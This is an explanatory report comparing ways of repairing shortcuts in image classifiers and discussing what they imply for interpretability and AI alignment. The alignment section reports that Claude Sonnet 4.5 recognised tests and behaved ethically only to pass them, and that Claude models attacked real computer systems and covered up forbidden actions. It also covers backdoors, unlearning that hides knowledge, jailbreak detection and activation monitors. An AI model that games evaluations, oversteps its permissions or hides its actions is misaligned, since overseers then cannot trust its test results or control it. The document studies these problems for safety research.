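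Two of the explanation-based repairs were P-ClArC, which projects out the shortcut's direction, and RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity to it. Delzer and Bender trained the later layers further after the projection, which the original P-ClArC does not do.

The other was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which retrains the classifier on counterfactual pictures, much like the repair for the freight-car model. A teacher judges which pictures changed the classifier's answer but not the true class, so the method needs no group labels.

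The authors had a stake in CFKD, since Bender led the 2023 paper that introduced it and both contributed to a later one. CFKD also had access to unbiased judgements in this comparison, because its teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups when the methods that needed group labels received correct ones.

| Task (shortcut) | Rare groups | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
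|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 2 | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Brightness of a square | 1 | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 2 | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 1 | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 2 | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
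| Blond hair (gender) | 1 | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Breast cancer (hospital's colour cast) | 2 | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Breast cancer (hospital's colour cast) | 1 | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicle stage (size) | natural mix | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Explanation-based methods generally did better than the other fixes. CFKD came first in six of the nine tests and RR-ClArC in two. Average accuracy across the nine tests rose from 64.7% to 84.1% with CFKD, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 75.2% with P-ClArC, compared with 71.3% for Group DRO and 68.8% for DFR.

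Worst-group accuracy gives a less favourable picture, especially on medical images. These are averages of the published figures.

| Tests | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six on squares and faces | 16.8% | 28.0% | 39.8% | 39.5% | 59.1% | 70.3% |
| Three on medical images | 33.1% | 51.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% | 63.4% | 49.6% |

On squares and faces, RR-ClArC and CFKD were far ahead, while P-ClArC did no better than Group DRO. On the medical images, Group DRO did about as well as the two ClArC methods, and CFKD had the lowest average of the five repairs. In one breast-cancer test, CFKD reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not work out why, because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the altered tissue images were realistic. A pathologist might have spotted the problem, but the most resource-intensive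 method would then have needed a specialist's time as well.

Small differences in these tables mean little, since each test used only one starting model. The conditions were also unusually hard for the two alternatives. DFR normally uses images that the network has not seen, but here it reused training images. In most tests, the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. DFR came second on the follicles, where it had 93 images from each group.

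Group DRO normally trains a model from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to models that had already learned the shortcut. The same alternatives did much better when Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested research models on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy was 75.8% with ordinary training, 91.0% with Group DRO and 89.8% with DFR. Explanation-based repairs may therefore have a large advantage only when there are very few examples of the shortcut misleading the model.

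### Unreliable labels and too few images for tuning

Every repair method in the comparison except CFKD requires labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Engineers rarely have these labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy. They obtained usable labels in only five of the nine tests.

| Average over those five tests | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
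| Correct labels | 69.6% | 71.0% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| SpRAy's labels | 65.7% | 70.2% | 74.3% | 75.8% |

The uncorrected models averaged 63.7% on the same tests, so most of the benefit remained on average. But the results varied widely. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels scored 68.8%, which was lower than the uncorrected model's score.

SpRAy worked almost perfectly for background brightness but poorly for subtler shortcuts. In one watermark test, only six of the 30 images it assigned to a rare group belonged there. The watermark appeared in every picture and varied only in strength, which is harder to detect than a mark that is either present or absent.

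For blond hair, SpRAy often grouped pictures by background colour instead of gender. In one breast-cancer test, it separated out images with a black bar, which appeared only on healthy tissue. These may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planned, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this.

In Delzer and Bender's tests, SpRAy's automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels. They usually had to plot the results and mark the clusters by hand, and they already knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone who didn't know this could have found the same clusters. SpRAy therefore reduces the work of labelling a suspected shortcut, but it was not a dependable way to discover one in these tests.

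The tiny validation sets caused a separate problem. A rare group with only two validation images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. If there are two such groups and an edited model has an even chance of getting each image right, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right.

Delzer and Bender tried at least 52 settings for P-ClArC, covering 13 places to insert the projection, two classes to fit the direction from and two ways of fitting it. If every setting were as poor as the one in this example, about three would still be expected to look perfect on the rare groups.

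Validation results were sometimes misleading. In one blond-hair test, projecting after the first layer scored best on the validation images, but projecting after the sixth scored best on the test images. On the follicles, fitting the direction in another way would have raised P-ClArC's accuracy from 76.6% to 81.1%, but that version scored lower on the validation images.

RR-ClArC was even harder to tune. The researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million, and settings that worked on one dataset could fail on another. Group DRO had few settings to choose, which left less room for a lucky result and probably helped make it more consistent.

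### Shortcuts that come in groups

Each test in the comparison had one intended shortcut, but real models often rely on several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues report in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Their UrbanCars dataset contains two shortcuts, the background scene and an object that appears with the car.

Suppose the background and the object each match the label in 95% of training images, independently of each other. An engineer reweights the images so that the background matches the label only half the time and no longer helps predict it. The object still matches 95% of the time, so the network can recover much of its lost accuracy by relying more on the object. A test that varied only the background would show a successful repair.

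This makes an incomplete diagnosis more dangerous than it may seem. If someone finds the graffiti on freight cars but misses the rail tracks, correcting for the graffiti could make the classifier depend more on the tracks.

### Cues that spread through the network

Even when an engineer knows the shortcut, an edit may come too late in the network's processing. Wang and Lu studied this by pairing each image with a copy that lacked the cue, such as the background. They ran both through the same network. At one layer at a time, they took the activations at the cue's position in the original image and replaced them with those from the copy. They then measured how much of the cue's effect disappeared:

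$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z'}$$

Here $z$ is the score for the predicted class on the original image, $z'$ is the score on the copy without the cue, and $z_l$ is the score after the replacement at layer $l$. Suppose the score is 10 with the cue and 4 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 4.6, then $W_l$ is 0.9, meaning the replacement removed 90% of the cue's effect. A replacement at a late layer that lowers the score only to 9.4 removes 10%.

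Wang and Lu call it "lock-in" when this value falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers. They found it in 86% to 93% of the cases they examined, depending on the dataset and network. Lock-in typically began about 57% to 66% of the way through the network, though this varied between images. Traces of the cue usually started to spread to other positions before local replacement stopped working.

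The repair, Evidence Reset, chooses a layer before lock-in for each image and fills in the activations at the cue's position from the surrounding area. The table compares it with other methods, with results averaged over two kinds of network that started from public weights. Remaining influence measures how far the prediction still is from the model's prediction without the cue, so lower is better.

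| Repair | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, remaining influence | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| DFR | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 0.27 | 73.9% | 0.30 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

Choosing the layer separately for each image raised worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars, compared with the best fixed layer. The comparison is fair because both versions used the same training data and the same method of filling in activations. The result also helps explain why Delzer and Bender found the choice of layer so important and so hard to predict.

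The comparison with Group DRO and DFR is less fair. Evidence Reset needs a mask showing where the cue is in every new image, and the other two methods do not. The researchers also trained it to reproduce the model's predictions without the cue, so it should do well when measured on that. An engineer could use it for a known watermark whose location is also known, but not to find an unknown shortcut.

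Repairs made after lock-in can still work. DFR changes only the last layer, well after lock-in usually begins, yet it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14 points. It could do this because it can reweight information from the whole image, whereas Wang and Lu's test replaced activations only at the cue's original position. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt local edits, such as erasing the activations around a watermark, but much weaker evidence against projecting a concept direction out of the whole representation.

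### Removing a concept and then retraining

Concept bottleneck models should be the easiest networks to edit. They score an image for a list of readable concepts, such as "beach" or "long beak", and a simple final layer turns those scores into a label. An expert who sees that a bird classifier relies on "beach" can delete that concept from the list.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why deleting a concept may not be enough to fix a model. Other concepts may still carry some of the same information. For example, a bird classifier may still use "sand" or "waves" after someone deletes "beach". The model may also have relied so heavily on the deleted concept that it never learned to use the bird itself, in which case its accuracy falls.

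Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concept to guide further training. It scores every training image for the unwanted concept, so nobody has to label the images by hand. It then shuffles the class labels to create a second dataset in which the concept and the label are unrelated. By comparing the two datasets, it estimates a weight for each image:

$$u = \frac{\text{frequency of this combination after shuffling}}{\text{frequency of this combination in the real data}}$$

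Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and half the pictures show water, but waterbirds on water make up 45% of the data and waterbirds on land only 5%. After shuffling, each combination makes up 25%, so a waterbird on water gets a weight of about 0.56 and one on land gets a weight of 5. Very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also creates altered copies of pictures with low weights, such as by adding an unrelated background to a waterbird on water. It then retrains the model on the weighted pictures.

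CBDebug combines the two approaches that Delzer and Bender compared. It uses an explanation to identify the unwanted concept, then corrects the model by reweighting, much as methods that use group labels do. It avoids SpRAy's difficult clustering step, but an expert still has to recognise which concepts are unwanted.

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on two types of research models, using datasets with known shortcuts. They report that it improved worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model and outperformed earlier ways of retraining such models. The 26% figure compares the whole procedure with no repair, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the reweighting.

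## What the vision record implies for AI alignment

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Some alignment researchers hope to find and fix faults inside language models, as others have tried to do with image classifiers. They worry more about deception and harmful aims than about watermarks. Their evidence comes from Anthropic's production models, public language models, and research models with planted faults.

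### The hope of a scan that finds deception

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that nobody can reliably predict what a model will do, because developers train models instead of programming them. It also argues that testing a model's behaviour is a poor way to detect deceit, because a deceptive model would try to pass the test. Amodei compares this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

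Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI models, which would probably reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and flaws that let users get past its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, try to fix the problems and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. He expected such a tool within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

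In a small experiment at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, including some that made good use of interpretability tools. The tools can help find such faults, but the experiment doesn't show whether the teams needed them.

### The sceptics' case

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They object to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons and the connections between them. They think large networks are complex in the same way as the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind would fit in about a kilobyte.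 An explanation that short must leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a decade of disappointments in interpretability research and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Researchers studying BERT, an early language model, saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron, but it vanished when they switched to another collection of text. A DeepMind team spent months tracing how the much larger Chinchilla model did one task. The parts they identified explained less of its performance when the format of the task changed slightly.

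The argument about size applies to explaining a whole model, but an engineer can fix one fault without doing that. Hufe and colleagues made CLIP much less vulnerable to written words by switching off at most a tenth of its attention heads, without explaining what the others did. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer. Linhardt and colleagues' pruned classifier became worse at finding blond people who wore hats, which there was no reason to expect from the trusted images.

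Hendrycks and Hiscott favour working on models' internals through representation engineering, which uses patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. The concept directions that researchers removed from image classifiers are patterns of this kind, so the vision record is also evidence about the sceptics' own proposal. Projecting out an artefact's direction sometimes ruined a classifier, while using the direction to guide further training worked much better.

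### Judging the tools by results

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) takes a position between these two. The company's interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, and was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made. It now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or training a probe. The team requires more elaborate methods to outperform these.

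Sparse autoencoders had failed such a comparison in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a public language model, even when the user had added a "jailbreak", wording designed to get past a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected a detector built from a few readable features to work better on these unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn shortcuts.

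An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the shifted prompts. The best single feature could not even fit the training data. About 20 features together did fit it, and they also worked on new prompts from the same sources, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted prompts.

One reason is that the autoencoder loses information when it rebuilds the activations. Training the probe on rebuilt activations lowered its score by 0.002 on prompts from the original sources and by 0.048 on the shifted prompts, so testing only on the original sources would have missed most of the loss.

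The autoencoder was more useful for finding a fault in the data. One of the features that best separated harmless prompts from harmful ones seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar shortcuts before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could expose such shortcuts too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative.

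The vision studies also support comparing interpretability-based edits with simpler methods. Blurring text in images protected CLIP from pasted words better than switching off attention heads did. In the 2026 comparison of five repairs, giving more weight to badly served groups worked about as well on medical images as the best explanation-based methods.

Critics of the pragmatic position think it gives up too much. One comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that demanding a payoff within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another commenter answers that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers have to choose between understanding the machine and improving the metric. It also warns that a tool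 that puts a model's activations into words can describe thoughts that the model never had.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind's team had already raised this problem. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and miss every case of strategic deception. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the real goal, including by testing on different data. Such checks are necessary because, with chest X-ray models, choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston sometimes made the gap larger at other hospitals.

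### What developers have done inside their own models

Anthropic has edited a production model's activations to test the model more reliably. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. As Google DeepMind recounts, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers therefore used a steering vector, which is typically the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one that looks like a test and one that doesn't. They subtracted this vector $v$ from the activations $a$:

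$$a' = a - \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting the vector raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 8%. The edit only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so some bad behaviour may have stayed hidden. But changing a model's activations can also cause bad behaviour by disrupting the model, and Google DeepMind's team considers ruling this out a core difficulty. A standard check is to subtract random vectors of the same size, much as Yasser and colleagues compared CLIP's gender heads with random heads. Still, the edit gave Anthropic a good reason to distrust the 0%.

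Steering a model during an audit is much easier than repairing it for use. Suppose the activations have a value of 3 along the "this is a test" direction during tests and 0 in ordinary conversation. Subtracting 3 brings the value to 0 in tests, but would bring it to −3 in ordinary conversation, which may be far from any value that occurred in training. That hardly matters in an audit, where every input is a test, but a permanent edit would have the same problem that P-ClArC had with clean photographs.

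A strong edit can also affect unrelated conversations. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" kept bringing up the bridge when nobody had asked about it. Anthropic intended this, but an edit meant to make a model more honest should not have side effects like that.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a full account of how networks work. Over the past year, the team has moved towards problems that developers already have, such as investigating why Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

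The team is also working on monitors that read a model's activations directly, because its written reasoning may become a less complete record of how it reaches its answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both companies changed direction, and at Google DeepMind, at least, this concedes the sceptics' point about complete reverse-engineering, because the team gives disappointment as a reason. Lindsey puts more weight on growing demand from safety work. A company that uses these tools to explain its own incidents evidently finds some practical value in them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that returns are roughly nonexistent. But so far the tools have been useful for diagnosis. In none of these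 cases did engineers permanently remove a fault from a released model and then check the repair in new situations.

### What carries over from vision

The difficulty of finding unknown faults probably carries over to AI alignment. People who used explanations of image classifiers mostly found shortcuts that they already suspected or that caused visible errors. They wouldn't already suspect a well-hidden tendency to deceive, and it wouldn't cause visible errors. There are exceptions in both fields, such as the rail tracks that turned out to influence a freight-car classifier and the question marks in the harmful-request data.

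Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, that looking at individual neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in public language models that had gone through further training. The researchers knew the behaviours were there and could compare each neuron with the same neuron before that training. OrthoPurify's backdoor repair also relied on a clean original. A developer has earlier versions of its own models, so it could look for anything that later training introduced. The comparison would not help with a tendency already in the earliest version.

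Vision researchers often tested an edit with the same signal they had used to design it, as Anders and colleagues did with the band-aid direction. Amodei's cycle of scanning, treating and scanning again could have the same problem if the second scan uses the signal that guided the treatment.

After some attempts to remove gender from face recognition embeddings, one probe could no longer detect it but another still could. Similarly, if a developer trains a language model until a deception probe stops responding, the model may still represent deception in a way that the probe cannot detect. The developer should therefore check the trained model with a method that was not used in the training.

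Behaviour that seems gone can also come back. Backdoored image classifiers quickly relearned their backdoors after repairs that had appeared to work, and TrojAI's final report describes complete removal as an unsolved problem.

Shone and Dunlap found something similar in language models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, a process called unlearning. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. Hendrycks and Hiscott list unlearning as one area where representation engineering has made progress. Shone and Dunlap's result is not specific to that approach, but it means that a low score on a cybersecurity test is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

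Examining neurons helped reveal how the unlearning methods worked. The parallel with backdoors is therefore a reason both to distrust edits and to use interpretability to check them, regardless of who made them or how they chose what to change.

One finding from vision is more encouraging for alignment. Explanation-based repairs beat standard methods by the widest margin on tasks with only a handful of images in which the shortcut misled the model. Alignment researchers similarly have few confirmed examples of serious deception outside artificial tests. But the engineers in the vision comparison already knew which shortcut to correct.

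### Where language models differ

Scale is the most obvious difference. Hufe and colleagues could rank a few hundred attention heads and try switching them off one at a time. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. AI agents can now carry out some of the investigation, so scale is less of an obstacle than it was.

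Google DeepMind also describes a problem called self-repair, which agents do not solve. When researchers switch off one part of a language model, other parts can compensate, so the test understates what the first part was doing. A search like the one Hufe and colleagues used could miss a component because other parts compensated for it.

Faults in language models are also harder to separate from useful abilities. A perfect edit would remove a watermark's influence without losing anything useful, but a model needs the concept of deception to recognise a scam, understand a spy novel or warn a user about a dishonest contract. Switching off CLIP's text heads made it much worse at reading words, and deleting everything to do with deception could do similar damage to these abilities. Developers want to remove only the tendency to deceive the people a model works for, which may be much harder to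 locate than the concept.

Smith and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem. They suspect that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, which would explain why a few features could not capture it. The linear probe still detected it almost perfectly. A broad, fuzzy category can therefore be easy to detect, which helps with monitoring, but may still be hard to remove cleanly.

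An image classifier cannot detect that it is being tested. If it does well on test photographs and badly in use, that is because the photographs differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently in tests because it recognised them, and running more tests does not help if the model can recognise those too. The closest parallel in vision is a backdoor, which ordinary tests also miss.

An edit is harder to verify when the model can recognise tests. Someone who corrects a skin-lesion classifier can count its mistakes on photographs with known diagnoses, but good behaviour in an alignment test may only show that the edited model still recognises tests. Amodei's argument is also stronger now than when he published it, because behavioural tests produced a wrong result in a real audit and an edit to the model's activations exposed the error. The record from image classifiers cannot show how much weight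 to give this problem, because their engineers never faced it.

### Whether neurons are easier to read than researchers thought

Language models may also be easier to interpret than older image classifiers appeared to be. For years, many researchers believed that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, an idea called superposition. A famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons were like this, changing one would usually damage something unrelated.

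Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence. He retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier used in much of the early work, with later improvements to its design but the same size and training data. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

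In a preliminary audit of the public language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata split each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activations, and counted them separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job, and he advises against relying heavily on any one score.

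Other studies partly support him. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can trace a model's computations using about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in the public model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy which passages would activate it, though the task was easier because the other passages were random text.

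Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined how this result changes with model size, using 23 public models and allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but many more neurons in total, for each token (a word or piece of a word).

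| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 → 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 → 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 → 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 → 170,000 |

These counts are compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because a network can use many neurons that each have a clear job. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure. Still, if 2% to 4% of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs were not understood, that would be about 5,700 to 11,400 neurons for every token. Someone trying to rule out deception could not ignore them, though an engineer looking for a watermark perhaps could.

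testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises another doubt. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the same methods work on their private models. And one of the original reasons for interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. A neuron's description comes from the text that researchers used to study it, and as the BERT example showed, a description that fits one collection of text may not fit another.

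Readable neurons would not necessarily make narrow edits easy either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. To read these contributions, they used a technique for identifying the concepts that a model is ready to put into words (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

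One example is a neuron in the public model Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's function is simple and easy to interpret, but an engineer who switched it off to stop the model from answering questions about the hacking tool would also weaken its answers about the Bible.

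Shone and Dunlap also found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represent related concepts, so a person can see how the model recalls the fact, but each neuron may also help the model recall other facts. If dangerous knowledge and harmful tendencies are stored in the same way, cleaner neurons will help engineers diagnose a fault and predict what a repair might damage. But the repair will still have to change many parts of the model, and engineers will have to test every ability that shares those parts.
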